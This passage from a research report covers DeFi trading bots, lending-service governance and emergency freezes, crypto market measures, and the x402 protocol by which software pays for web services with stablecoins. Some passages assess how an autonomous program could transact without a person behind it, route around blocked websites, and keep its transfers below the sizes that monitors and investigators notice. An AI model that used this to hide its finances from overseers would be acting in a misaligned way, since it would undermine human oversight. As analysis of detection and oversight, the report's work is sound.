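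The bots' share of activity depends on which transactions are counted. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, identified 5.04 million arbitrage, sandwich and liquidation transactions on Ethereum between September 2024 and October 2026, or about 6,600 a day. Ethereum processes more than a million transactions a day, so these are under 1% of the total. But Wu's strict rules leave out some real arbitrage, as well as trades between a blockchain and an ordinary exchange. On layer 2 blockchains, bots also send huge numbers of speculative transactions to search for profit, and mostly find none. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) cites studies that attribute much of the recent growth in layer 2 transactions to this probing.

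Trades between Ethereum and ordinary exchanges often take up less than 2% of the space in blocks but contribute more than 15% of the blocks' value. Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, estimated that 19 trading operations earned $233.8 million from 7.2 million such trades in 19 months, before paying block builders. Three of them earned about three-quarters of that. Some had exclusive arrangements with a builder and passed most of their gains on to it. An independent program would struggle to compete, since it would also need capital on both Ethereum and an ordinary exchange, and very fast connections.

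More programs have entered the kinds of trading that depend mainly on code and public data, as the *AIDA* figures show.

| Strategy | Active addresses, late 2024 | Active addresses, third quarter of 2026 | Share of trades by the top 50, late 2024 | Share of trades by the top 50, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage | 914 | 3,749 | 80% | 50% |
| Sandwich attacks | 207 | 133 | nearly 100% | 98% |
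| Liquidations | 98 | 134 | 92% | 92% |

One operator can use several addresses, so the number of competitors may have grown less than the number of addresses in the table. Wu thinks AI coding tools have made bots easier to build, and tested this by looking at outages at AI companies. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of addresses releasing new trading contracts fell to 67% of its usual level (95% confidence interval: 49% to 92%). Arbitrage by existing bots hardly changed. This is good evidence that developers use AI to write bots, but it doesn't show that AI caused the fourfold increase in arbitrage addresses.

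AI models are too slow to make the trades themselves, because a call to one can take several seconds and a winning bot has to react in milliseconds. But the models can prepare a strategy in advance. *EVAGE* (2026) presents a group of AI agents that write and adapt trading bots.

Traders can try to hide from sandwich bots by sending their orders privately to a block builder, or by using a blockchain that doesn't show pending transactions to everyone. Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, searched six blockchains for attacks on trades with some protection of this kind. They found 28.0 million attacks on Solana between July 2023 and June 2026. These attacks earned 8,631 bots $345 million after fees, or about $12 per attack. On Ethereum, seven specialized bots made 30,607 attacks on private transactions and kept about $255,000. The researchers found no attacks on Arbitrum.

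Researchers found only 1,889 sandwich attacks on Base. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) likewise concludes that most trades that look like sandwich attacks on layer 2 blockchains aren't attacks, since the typical profit is about zero. But some attackers on Base didn't need to see pending orders, because their victims traded so predictably. A program that buys the same token at noon every day is vulnerable to such attacks, and can reduce the risk by varying the time and size of its purchases.

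### Who controls the lending services

A Uniswap pool needs little supervision, since its formula works for any two tokens at any price. A lending service needs someone to choose which tokens to accept as collateral, set the liquidation thresholds, and provide token prices. At Aave, holders of a governance token vote on these decisions, with one vote per token.

Born and colleagues studied voting at Aave, Uniswap and two other projects in November 2022 and May 2023. The 100 largest holders had over 80% of the tokens. This figure somewhat overstates the concentration of power, because some of those holders were exchanges that may have held tokens for thousands of customers. Most of the top voters were delegates, who vote on behalf of other holders, and the researchers couldn't identify about a third of the top voters.

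On some newer services, specialized companies called curators decide where to lend depositors' money. *Institutionalizing risk curation in decentralized credit* (2025) examines this arrangement. A few companies dominate here too. DefiLlama's *The Vault Economy* counts 55 curators, and the top three manage 75.9% of the money.

Voting can take days, so in an emergency the Protocol Guardian, the smaller group that can pause Aave, acts first. In April 2026 an attacker exploited a bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, to obtain rsETH. This token, issued by the project Kelp, should represent deposited ether. The attacker used the rsETH as collateral to borrow about $193 million of ether and a related token from Aave. The Guardian began freezing rsETH markets at about 19:00 UTC on April 18, according to *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026). Borrowers could still repay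 their loans, but nobody could deposit more rsETH or take out new loans against it.

The Guardian also froze ether on six Aave markets across five blockchains, according to BlockSec (2026). In the forum thread *rsETH incident* (2026), one user blamed Aave for accepting too many risky tokens. Galaxy, a financial company, estimated Aave's bad debt at $123.7 million to $230.1 million, depending on who bore the losses. Borrowers had taken all the money in the main stablecoin pools, so a program with USDC there could not have withdrawn it. Three other lending services froze rsETH within hours, according to The Defiant. Morpho, which keeps each lending market separate, had only about $1 million at risk.

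Arbitrum's emergency council also intervened. With help from law enforcement, it froze 30,766 ether (about $71.2 million) linked to the attacker, according to ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026). This was more than three times the amount it froze after the Binance theft in October.

Whoever supplies prices also has power over loans. Morpho, for example, calculates a loan's health factor using the collateral price an oracle reports. If an oracle reported ether's price as 13% too low, a liquidator could take part of the collateral in the earlier example even though ether's market price hadn't moved. If the reported price is too high, a borrower can borrow more than the collateral is worth and abandon the collateral, as the Tectonic thief did.

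### The argument over decentralization

The BIS paper argues that full decentralization is an illusion because nobody can write code that covers every situation. Someone has to decide the cases it leaves out, and large token holders tend to gain that power. The paper also warns that DeFi has no equivalent of banks, which can lend more in a crisis, and that it mostly serves speculation. Aave's troubles in April 2026 support the first two criticisms. A small group had to step in, and depositors couldn't withdraw from the emptied pools until borrowers repaid or someone added money.

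The argument is weaker for Uniswap. Token holders there can turn on certain fees within fixed limits, but they can't stop trading or change the core contracts. In *On DeFi and On-Chain CeFi*, Schuler, Cloots and Schär propose judging each project by who can actually control it. They would regulate projects with "fake decentralization" as financial intermediaries, but think that truly independent ones could make finance more open and transparent. Ledger Insights' *How to regulate Decentralized Finance. Or not* quotes their conclusion that most of what people call DeFi has "severe centralization vectors".

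Another reply is that concentrated voting doesn't make DeFi the same as a bank. Park (2025), in *DeFi vs. TradFi*, emphasizes that users can keep their own assets and take part without an intermediary's approval, which changes how financial services are organized and challenges existing regulation. The BIS has moved only partway toward this view. In *Cryptocurrencies and decentralised finance* (2025), its researchers still find the same economic forces at work as in traditional finance, but call for regulation tailored to DeFi. In City AM's *DeFi*, a commentator considered whether the 2021 paper's use of concepts from older markets reflected a misunderstanding of DeFi, and concluded that dismissing its analysis would be hard to justify.

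Aave's voters and Guardian usually change the terms for a whole market. They can stop everyone from borrowing against rsETH, for example, but they don't normally review individual borrowers or ask who they are, whereas a bank can close one customer's account.

### Blocked websites and approved addresses

Most people use smart contracts through a website, and the company that runs it can turn them away. Uniswap Labs' *Asset blocking policy* allows the company to block particular tokens, addresses linked to sanctions or crime, and any other address at its discretion. The Block's *Uniswap has blocked 253 crypto addresses related to stolen funds or sanctions* reported on the address screening in 2022, when the company was sending visitors' addresses to TRM Labs for a risk rating. People who think they were wrongly blocked can email the company, according to Uniswap Labs' *Address Screening Guide*.

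The screening could affect people who had done nothing wrong. In Blockworks' *Wallets Banned by Uniswap Labs for Alleged Crimes*, a developer said that dealing with a "bad" address could contribute to a wallet being blocked. Someone had already sent small amounts of ether from Tornado Cash to dozens of well-known people, who could not refuse it.

None of this closes the contracts to blocked users, who can go to another website or run a copy of one at home. Uniswap Labs says it controls access only through its own app. A program can bypass these websites by sending its transactions straight to the contract. Regulators have also concentrated on the company. The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2024), issued an order against Uniswap Labs over leveraged tokens that people could trade through its website.

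A program can't get around a restriction in the token's own contract so easily. Tokenized securities are shares, bonds or fund units that an issuer records as tokens on a blockchain. Their contracts often reject transfers to any address that isn't on an approved list, and investors have to pass the issuer's identity checks to get on it. By contrast, any address can receive USDC unless Circle has blocked it.

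BlackRock's tokenized money-market fund uses such a list. Franklin Templeton and UBS have also launched tokenized funds, and the sector grew 265% in one year, according to data Avan-Nomayo cited in DL News. A program could hold units of a fund like BlackRock's only at an address registered to an approved investor. It could create a Uniswap pool for them, but the fund's contract would reject any transfer into the pool unless the issuer had also approved the pool's address.

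## How large these systems are

### Four measures of size

All cryptocurrency was worth about $1.71 trillion on December 6, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Gains 11.83% as Crypto Market Value Climbs to $1.71 Trillion* (2026). Bitcoin made up 54.8% of this and ether 10.3%. Nine days earlier the total was $2.08 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Crypto Market Value Falls 3.74% to $2.08 Trillion on Nov. 27* (2026). The table adds three other common measures. The November stablecoin figure is from DefiLlama, as cited in EconoTimes' *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62 Billion* (2026), and the October figures are from EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Hits Lowest Since Aug. 21* (2026).

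| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Value of all cryptocurrency | $1.71 trillion (December 6) | $2.08 trillion (November 27) |
| Stablecoin supply | $283.6 billion (November 27) | $296.6 billion (October 30) |
| Total value locked (TVL) in DeFi | $84.0 billion (October 30) | $87.8 billion (October 26) |
| Trading volume over 24 hours | $137.4 billion (December 6) | $73.5 billion (November 27) |

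The first three rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money more than once. One USDC coin in an Aave pool can count in all three.

Market value is the latest price of a coin multiplied by the number of coins. It includes coins whose owners have lost the keys, and it assumes that every coin could sell at the latest price. That assumption can be badly wrong for small tokens, because a large sale would push the price down.

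Stablecoin supply is a more reliable measure of size, because the price hardly moves and each token's contract records how many coins exist. Data providers still have to decide which tokens qualify and whether to count coins that an issuer has created but not yet sold.

TVL, the dollar value of assets in DeFi contracts, is harder to interpret because it rises and falls with token prices. A contract that held 1,000 ether throughout had a TVL of about $2.2 million at the end of October and $1.3 million on December 5. Total TVL has therefore probably dropped well below $84 billion since October.

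Providers also disagree about what to include. Lido takes users' ether, commits it to Ethereum's proof-of-stake system and gives them a token called stETH, which they can deposit in Aave. Counting both the ether at Lido and the stETH at Aave counts the same money twice, but leaving out Lido misses any stETH that owners keep rather than deposit. Lido held roughly 9 million ether in 2025. At the end of October 2026, that much ether would have been worth about $20 billion, nearly a quarter of the published TVL.

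Loans cause a similar problem. The borrower in the last section, who turned $10,000 of ether into $33,000 with $23,000 of debt, adds $33,000 to TVL if a provider counts all deposits, but $10,000 if it subtracts borrowed money. Aave alone had lent out nearly $12 billion in November, so staking and loans together can make two correctly calculated totals for the same month differ by tens of billions of dollars.

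Trading volume is the easiest of the four to fake. Exchanges report their own figures, and a trader can inflate them by trading between their own accounts. In 2019 the fund manager Bitwise told the US securities regulator that about 95% of reported bitcoin trading was fake or had no economic purpose. Even genuine volume is a poor measure of growth, since people trade a lot when they are frightened. Volume nearly doubled between November 27 and December 6, while the market lost 18% of its value.

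### Why the market shrank in autumn 2026

Stablecoin supply was already below $300 billion on October 24, five days before thieves emptied wallets at Binance, so the theft can't have started the decline. It may have made the decline worse. Analysts quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *World’s biggest crypto heist* (2026) said the theft could shake faith in digital assets.

Stablecoin supply then fell by $14.8 billion in November, the largest monthly drop since TerraUSD collapsed in May 2022. That left it $20.8 billion lower than at the start of the year, according to CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026). Dune's June figure of $312 billion suggests a larger fall since the summer, but Dune and DefiLlama may not count the same tokens.

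The research company Kaiko counted about $12 billion in net redemptions across 11 stablecoins in the 30 days to November 13, with USDT and USDC each losing about 4% of their supply. Stone (2026) reports in *$12B in Stablecoins Redeemed in 30 Days* that a Kaiko analyst thought the money was leaving cryptocurrency instead of moving within it. This is the natural reading of redemptions, though some of the dollars could have gone back into bitcoin or into a stablecoin that Kaiko doesn't track.

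Most of the fall in market value came later and had a different cause. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to remove several unapproved methods, some of which cryptocurrencies use. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken these methods.

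Bitcoin fell almost 14% the next day, to its lowest price since August 2024. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) notes that investors were already nervous about rising interest rates. By the weekend the price had touched $41,400. The fall was steeper because exchanges automatically close cryptocurrency bets made with borrowed money when losses get too large. Exchanges closed $4.48 billion of these bets in 24 hours, according to *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

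On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that each had found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, adds that both companies plan to move their own systems to newer methods without these weaknesses by mid-2027. Bitcoin recovered to about $46,500 on December 6.

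The companies and the government haven't named the affected systems, and there is no public evidence that anyone can break Bitcoin's cryptography. Someone who learned to calculate a private key from a public key could spend other people's money. Geoffrey Kendrick of the bank Standard Chartered estimates that about 2 million bitcoin, worth some $93 billion at the December 6 price, are in self-custody wallets whose public keys are already visible. Kendrick thinks the problem is solvable but that a response is harder to coordinate because Bitcoin has no central operator, 凤凰网科技 reports. A bank could replace its cryptography and move its customers' accounts over, but the holder of a Bitcoin key has to move the coins personally.

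### Why most transfers aren't payments

Stablecoins change hands far more often than people use them to buy things. The flash loan example in the last section involved four transfers totaling 80,588 USDC (the loan, the purchase, the sale and the repayment), but nobody bought any goods or services.

Transfers like these dominate some blockchains. Dune counted about $6.4 trillion of transfers in June 2026 across nine large stablecoin-blockchain pairs. USDC on Base accounted for $2.6 trillion of this with a supply of only about $4.2 billion, so each coin moved around 20 times a day on average. About 96% of that volume came from flash loans and tokens moving into and out of exchange pools. USDT on Tron had a much larger supply, about $90 billion, but only about $700 billion of transfers, about 79% of which were plain transfers from one address to another.

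In February 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey and the data company Artemis estimated how much of the money moved in stablecoins was for payments. McKinsey's *Stablecoins in payments* starts from published totals of up to $35 trillion of transfers a year. The researchers looked for patterns that fit commercial transfers, settlement, payroll or remittances, and excluded trading, exchanges moving coins between their own wallets, and smart contracts that send the same money around repeatedly. They estimated that payments came to about $390 billion in 2025, or 1.1% of the $35 trillion.

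McKinsey's *Stablecoins find their niche* (2026) divides the $390 billion by who paid whom.

| Payer and recipient | Stablecoin payments, 2025 | Share of all such payments worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Business to business | $226 billion | 0.01% |
| Person to person | $77 billion | 0.37% |
| Person to business | $76 billion | 0.11% |
| Business to person | $11 billion | 0.01% |

Stablecoin payments between businesses grew by 733% in a year, from about $27 billion, and made up most of the overall increase. Stablecoins accounted for a larger share of payments between individuals than of payments between businesses, but still less than 1%.

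McKinsey attributes $245 billion to senders in Asia, almost all of them in Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan, and less than $1 billion each to Latin America and Africa. This is surprising because people in countries with unstable currencies are among the keenest users of stablecoins. One possible explanation is that many of these users keep their coins with an exchange. When one customer of an exchange pays another, the exchange can adjust its own records without a transfer on the blockchain, so a count based on blockchain data would miss the payment.

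### Other ways to count payments

*Payment Methodology* describes the three-step filter that Boston Consulting Group (BCG) uses. First, BCG removes transactions by bots, movements of coins between blockchains, and the intermediate steps of a trade. Next, it guesses the purpose of each remaining transfer from the two wallets' behavior, such as how much they send, how often, and to how many other wallets. Finally, it classifies doubtful cases as investment or trading.

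If a company's wallet sends between $2,000 and $5,000 to the same 40 people at the end of each month, the transfers look like payroll because the money doesn't come back and the pattern repeats. If a wallet sends $50,000 to an address and receives $50,100 an hour later, the transfers look like trading. A $20,000 stablecoin payment for a used car is harder to classify because it is large and never repeats. BCG says its cautious rules probably understate real payments.

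Dune's later count is lower. It found $95 billion of ordinary commercial payments in USDT and $14 billion in USDC in the first half of 2026, or about $218 billion at an annual rate. Payments between businesses came to $48 billion in that half-year, or $96 billion at an annual rate, less than half of what McKinsey found for 2025. The gap is more likely to come from a difference in method than from a fall in payments, since stablecoin supply grew by 27% in the year to June. Dune also counts card spending and payments by AI agents separately, but both are small compared with ordinary commerce.

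The estimates range widely, from $218 billion to $390 billion, but both imply that payments are a small share of raw transfers. The payments Dune identified averaged $18 billion a month, less than 0.3% of the transfers it counted in June. McKinsey put the share at about 1%. Real payments could come close to the raw totals only if the filters were missing more than 98% of them.

These methods may be much worse at counting payments by software. A program that buys data from hundreds of sellers, at all hours and for a few cents each time, behaves much like the bots that BCG removes in its first step. Most automated traffic is trading, so excluding it makes sense for now. But if AI agents start buying a lot from one another, these methods could miss much of the growth.

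### Comparisons with banks and cards

Stablecoin supply is an amount that exists at one moment, so it can be fairly compared with bank deposits. US commercial banks held about $18 trillion in deposits in late 2025. The $283.6 billion of stablecoins in November 2026 equals about 1.6% of that. All cryptocurrency together is worth less than a tenth of US deposits, and most of that value is in bitcoin and other coins with unstable prices.

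Payments and transfers are flows, which add up over time.

| Flow | Amount in a year |
|---|---|
| Stablecoin payments, McKinsey and Artemis (2025) | $0.39 trillion |
| Purchases on Visa cards (financial year 2025) | About $14 trillion |
| All stablecoin transfers | Up to $35 trillion |
| Transfers on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks (2024) | About $1,130 trillion |

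Stablecoin payments come to less than 3% of Visa's total, which consists mostly of purchases. All stablecoin transfers together are 2.5 times Visa's total, but they are more comparable in kind to Fedwire's, since both include huge sums that financial firms send back and forth. They equal about 3% of Fedwire's total.

McKinsey's own comparison gives stablecoins an even smaller share, 0.02% of global payments. The implied world total is nearly $2,000 trillion, many times the world's annual output, because it includes around $1,600 trillion of payments between businesses. Stablecoins' 0.11% share of what people pay to businesses is a better guide to how often shoppers use them.

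### What these sizes mean for one program

A program that earns and spends USDC doesn't affect any price, however large the payment, because it isn't trading. Prices matter only when it swaps one coin for another. A common rule of thumb in finance estimates how far an order will move the market:

price change ≈ typical daily price change × √(order size / daily trading volume)

Suppose ether has $10 billion of genuine trading a day across all exchanges and its price typically changes by 4% a day. Both numbers are assumptions meant to be roughly realistic.

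| Value of ether sold | Estimated fall in price |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.001% |
| $100,000 | 0.01% |
| $10 million | 0.13% |
| $1 billion | 1.3% |

If only a tenth of that volume were genuine, the falls would be about three times as large, which still wouldn't matter to a program selling $100,000. These figures assume that the program can trade across the whole market. If it can use only one modest pool, it may hit a limit at around $10,000, as in the last section. Selling an obscure token moves its price much more. If $100,000 of a token is traded each day and its price typically changes by 10% a day, selling $10,000 of it would push the price down by about 3%.

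DefiLlama counted 309 million addresses holding stablecoins in late November, with 64 million active over the month, according to EconoTimes. The average balance was about $900. A program with a few thousand dollars wouldn't stand out to anyone watching for large sums, but a $10 million transfer probably would, since services such as Whale Alert publish large transfers within minutes.

Real payments are also a much smaller market than trading. A program that spent $1 million a day would account for only 0.001% of all stablecoin transfers, but about 0.1% of the payments McKinsey found. An analyst who filtered out the trading would have a good chance of spotting it.

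Very large thefts attract attention quickly. Within two days of the Binance theft, TRM Labs had traced $6.36 billion in transfers across ten blockchains, EconoTimes reported in *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026).

Some of the frozen Tron addresses held less than $1,000, so small sums can attract attention too. An investigator could also use the wallet patterns that BCG uses to recognize bots to identify a program, even years later, because the blockchain keeps a record of every payment.

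## How software pays for web services with stablecoins

### One purchase, step by step

Companies that sell data or computing over the web usually ask customers to open an account, enter a card and copy an access key into their software. The x402 protocol lets a program skip these steps by including a stablecoin payment in its web request. The name comes from the web's code 402, "Payment Required". According to Visa, the web's engineers reserved the code in 1997 for everyday online payments that never arrived. Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the foundation behind x402 started in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

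Suppose a program is buying a company's latest accounts from a data seller for 10 cents. Following the steps in Coinbase's *How x402 Works*, the program first sends an ordinary web request. The server replies with code 402 and the price, the token, the blockchain and the address to pay. The program signs an authorization for 10 cents of USDC and repeats the request with the signature attached. The server can check the authorization itself, but Coinbase recommends leaving this to a facilitator, a service that checks x402 payments and submits them to the blockchain. If the authorization is valid, the server prepares the data and the facilitator submits the payment. Once the blockchain has recorded the payment, the server sends the data with a receipt.

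The authorization isn't a blockchain transaction. It is a signed message in a format called EIP-3009, which Kim, Britz and Knott proposed in *ERC-3009* (2020). (The two names refer to the same standard.)

| Field | In this purchase |
|---|---|
| From | The program's address |
| To | The seller's address |
| Value | 100,000, because USDC counts in millionths of a dollar |
| Valid after, valid before | A period of about a minute |
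| Nonce | A random number that the program uses only once |

Anyone can call a function in USDC's contract with these fields and the signature. The function checks that the authorization hasn't expired, that the program hasn't used the nonce before and that the signature matches the sender's address. Then it moves the money. The facilitator calls the function and pays the gas, so the program doesn't need any ether.

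The nonce is random, not a sequence number as in an ordinary Ethereum payment, so one stuck payment doesn't hold up the rest. A program can sign authorizations for 200 sellers at once, and they can go through in any order.

x402's *Exact Scheme*, the specification for fixed-price payments, lists seven checks for a facilitator to make before it submits anything. They include the program's balance, the time limit and a trial run of the transfer. The signature covers the recipient and the amount, so the facilitator can't redirect the money or take more. Coinbase's *FAQ* relies on this to answer the worry that a facilitator might steal funds or lie about settlement, but it deals only with the theft. A dishonest facilitator could still tell the seller that a payment had gone through when it hadn't, and the seller would have to look at the blockchain to find out.

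### When a purchase goes wrong

A program with 10 cents left could sign two 10-cent authorizations at the same moment. Both might pass the check, but only one can settle. Under Coinbase's sequence, the seller whose payment failed would have prepared the data but wouldn't have handed it over.

Some developers get this order wrong. Jin and colleagues found nine reports of payment faults in public software projects for AI agents. One server checked the payment and carried out paid tasks but never collected the money. Another rejected a payment that the buyer had properly authorized.

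The buyer has less protection than the seller. It can't reverse a settled payment, and it gets a refund only if the seller chooses to give one. If the accounts turn out to be three years old, the program has lost 10 cents and can avoid that seller in future. The risk is tolerable for small purchases, but this would be a poor way to buy a $2,000 data set from a stranger.

A fixed price also has to be known before the server starts work. This suits a weather reading at $0.001, the example in x402's *Exact*, but an AI model's cost depends on how much text it produces. A variant called "upto" lets the buyer authorize a maximum and the seller charge for actual use. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found this option in only 259 of the more than 25,000 offers they examined in Coinbase's public catalog of x402 services in June 2026. The 11 addresses behind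 those offers had earned at most $1,041 in total.

### What a 10-cent purchase costs

The payments company Stripe charges US sellers 2.9% plus $0.30 for a standard online card payment. On a 10-cent purchase this comes to

0.029 × $0.10 + $0.30 = $0.3029

so the seller would lose 20 cents on the sale. Ling and colleagues estimated that facilitators paid about $355,583 in gas for 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, or 0.26 cents each. A second estimate from a larger sample of receipts gives about 0.10 cents. The table uses the higher one.

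| Price | Card fee | Gas | Gas as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.001 | $0.30 | $0.0026 | 260% |
| $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.0026 | 2.6% |
| $1 | $0.33 | $0.0026 | 0.26% |
| $20 | $0.88 | $0.0026 | 0.013% |

Most purchases by software are too small for card fees to be practical. The trading firm Keyrock found that 76% of agents' payments were below $0.30, according to OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts.

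x402, too, is expensive for the smallest purchases. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) found that the median payment on Base in August was 0.6 cents, and that gas used up about a fifth of it. Coinbase also charges sellers 0.1 cents per blockchain transaction after the first 1,000 each month, which equals the price of the weather reading.

Sellers can avoid a separate gas fee for each purchase by combining payments. Circle runs a service in which the buyer deposits USDC once and then signs an authorization for each purchase. Circle adds these up and records only the net amounts on the blockchain, so thousands of purchases can share one gas fee.

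The card comparison is a little unfair, because people rarely buy web services 10 cents at a time. A developer can pay $50 by card for credit with one seller. The $1.75 fee, spread over 500 purchases, is 0.35 cents each, not much more than the gas. x402 has a clear advantage only if the program buys from many sellers a few times each, or if nobody is available to open an account and supply a card.

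### Rival protocols and the person behind the agent

Visa distinguishes agents that shop for a person, for example by booking a flight, from software that buys small services from other software. Shopping agents can use cards, and the protocols designed for them assume that a person is involved. OpenAI and Stripe's ACP lets people buy from merchants while talking to an AI assistant. Google's AP2 provides a way to verify that a user authorized an agent's purchase, according to Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs. Proof of authorization isn't an identity check, but a user who pays by card has normally passed one at a bank.

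The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched in March 2026, lets an agent pay with a stablecoin or by card. It uses the same 402 reply as x402, and Cloudflare's *MPP (Machine Payments Protocol)* notes that its creators have proposed their version as an internet standard. Stripe's *Machine payments* lists minimum payments of 0.01 USDC for stablecoins and $0.50 for cards. For frequent purchases, an agent can approve a spending limit and then sign a voucher for each request, and only the final balance is recorded on the blockchain.

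Paying by card through MPP requires a cardholder, but the protocol doesn't require one for stablecoin payments. In *Dune Digest 051*, Armani (2026) announced that agents could buy queries from Dune through MPP without a Dune account. Sellers face more checks than buyers. According to MPP's *Stripe charge*, anyone who accepts these payments through Stripe must first meet Stripe's eligibility and account requirements.

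A program with no person behind it can therefore use x402 or the stablecoin side of MPP. MPP handled only about $25,000 across roughly 115,000 payments in its first few weeks, so most of the evidence on who pays this way comes from x402.

### How many x402 payments are real purchases

Ling and colleagues identified 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million in total, made on Base between September 17, 2025 and June 23, 2026. The blockchain doesn't record whether a seller delivered anything, so the researchers traced who had funded each payer and where the recipients sent the money they received. They grouped addresses that shared an unusual funder or a distinctive pattern in the address itself, then sorted the payments into three tiers.

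| Tier | What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | An address paid itself, or the money circulated in a closed group and never left | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to the same group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any group linked to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

About 85% of the payments were therefore fictitious or internal. Three wallets made most of the fictitious payments. They paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other.

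The largest internal group belonged to a service called lnpay. Its funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to one lnpay address, which returned 98% of the money to the funder. Because the facilitators paid the gas, this cost the group only about $6,900, or 0.02 cents per payment.

Operators have a reason to do this, because public rankings sort x402 services by number of payments and the promoters of some tokens point to high payment counts. When the largest facilitator began charging a fee on January 1, 2026, daily payments on Base fell by about 684,000, the largest lasting drop in the period. Some of the big groups were already winding down that month, so the fee may not explain the whole drop.

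Some internal payments could be for real work. For example, a company that manages wallets for its customers' agents might fund them all from one account. Ling and colleagues say they can't tell from the blockchain whether an internal payment is for real work. To test how much their result depends on the grouping, they accepted only the groups with two or more kinds of evidence, and the share of fictitious and internal payments was still 72%.

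The estimated value of independent purchases ranges from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure is the unattributed money that reached a seller in Coinbase's catalog. It leaves out sellers not listed there, so the true amount could easily be higher. The upper figure adds $7.4 million of internal payments to $12.8 million of unattributed ones, so it counts everything that isn't provably fictitious. But an internal payment, by definition, didn't reach a seller outside the payer's group, so $12.8 million is the more sensible ceiling for purchases from independent sellers.

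Even that may be too high. The researchers trained software on examples labeled by people, and it classified 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like the manufactured ones. This is weak evidence, because real AI agents also make small, regular payments around the clock, and the labelers may have mistaken them for manufactured payers.

The timing of payments over the day is more informative. Frequent customers of listed services that didn't belong to any group paid much more often at some hours than others, while the fictitious and internal payers paid at almost the same rate day and night. Much of the credible demand seems to come from software that runs when people are working.

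Most sellers earn very little. The catalog's 25,163 offers on Base used only 811 payment addresses. Of those, 624 had received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. Bitquery found that the median seller on Base took in $2.50 in August 2026. Fewer than 6% of July's sellers received anything in August, but nearly all of those with 1,000 or more payments in July did.

### How many of the buyers are AI agents

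A genuine purchase can come from an AI agent or from a simple script that runs every hour, and the two look the same on a blockchain. Hodge tried to separate them, starting with 198.9 million x402 payments, worth $52.7 million, made on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.6 million, about half the money.

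Hodge then applied a loose test and a strict one. A payer passes the loose test if a facilitator submitted its payments, the payments averaged less than $1, and the amounts varied. Payers that passed accounted for 7.5% of the remaining money, or about $1.9 million. To pass the strict test, a payer must also have kept paying this way for months, and must either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. Payers that passed the strict test accounted for 0.6%, or about $154,000.

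The tests assume that an agent tries different services at different prices, while a script keeps buying the same thing. Hodge acknowledges that this may undercount agents, because many of today's agents may have one job and buy from one seller. An agent that checks the weather for a farm every morning would fail both tests. Varied prices also don't prove that a buyer is trying different services. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that paid a single address 13.2 million times in 52 days, at 183,820 different prices. Hodge's screen for bulk flows would probably have caught that wallet, but it could miss a smaller script.

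The strict figure is close to Ling and colleagues' lower bound of $187,861 only by coincidence, because Hodge asked what kind of buyer paid, while Ling and colleagues asked whether the money reached an independent seller.

Chainalysis is more optimistic. It looked at how new wallets behave, which is a better measure of adoption than a raw count of payments. In late 2025, the median new wallet paid for something 73 days after receiving its first deposit. By the third quarter of 2026, the median wait was only 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets that qualified for the comparison received another deposit within 30 days, up from roughly 71% a year earlier. Grigera Naón says this suggests that developers now pay for ongoing tasks instead of one-off experiments.

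That is plausible, and neither Hodge nor Ling and colleagues measured it. But an operator that funds hundreds of wallets and starts them immediately would produce the same pattern, so the figures would be stronger if they excluded groups of linked wallets. The same problem affects an earlier Chainalysis finding, reported by crypto.news, that payments over $1 rose from about half of the value sent through x402 to about 95% by early 2026. More than half the value that Ling and colleagues traced was fictitious, so larger payments don't necessarily mean larger purchases.

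Eric Jardine, the company's head of research, expects exponential growth. The number of buyers hasn't grown that way so far. Ling and colleagues counted 175,234 payers on Base in October 2025, when people were using x402 to create a speculative token called PING. Jin and colleagues counted 16,892 over 30 days in the summer of 2026. Hodge also found that the number of likely agents rose in the spring, peaked around midyear and then fell. These likely agents spent only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

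### Registered agents and their wallets

The public registry in Hodge's strict test follows ERC-8004, a standard for listing AI agents on a blockchain with their abilities and ratings from others. On August 3, 2026, Jin and colleagues found 386,665 registered identities on 26 blockchains. Registration is voluntary, and Hodge notes that nobody verifies who owns an agent, so one person could register a thousand.

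The ratings suggest that many of these identities are idle. BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain linked to Binance, had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the ratings. Base had 10% of the identities and 79% of the ratings.

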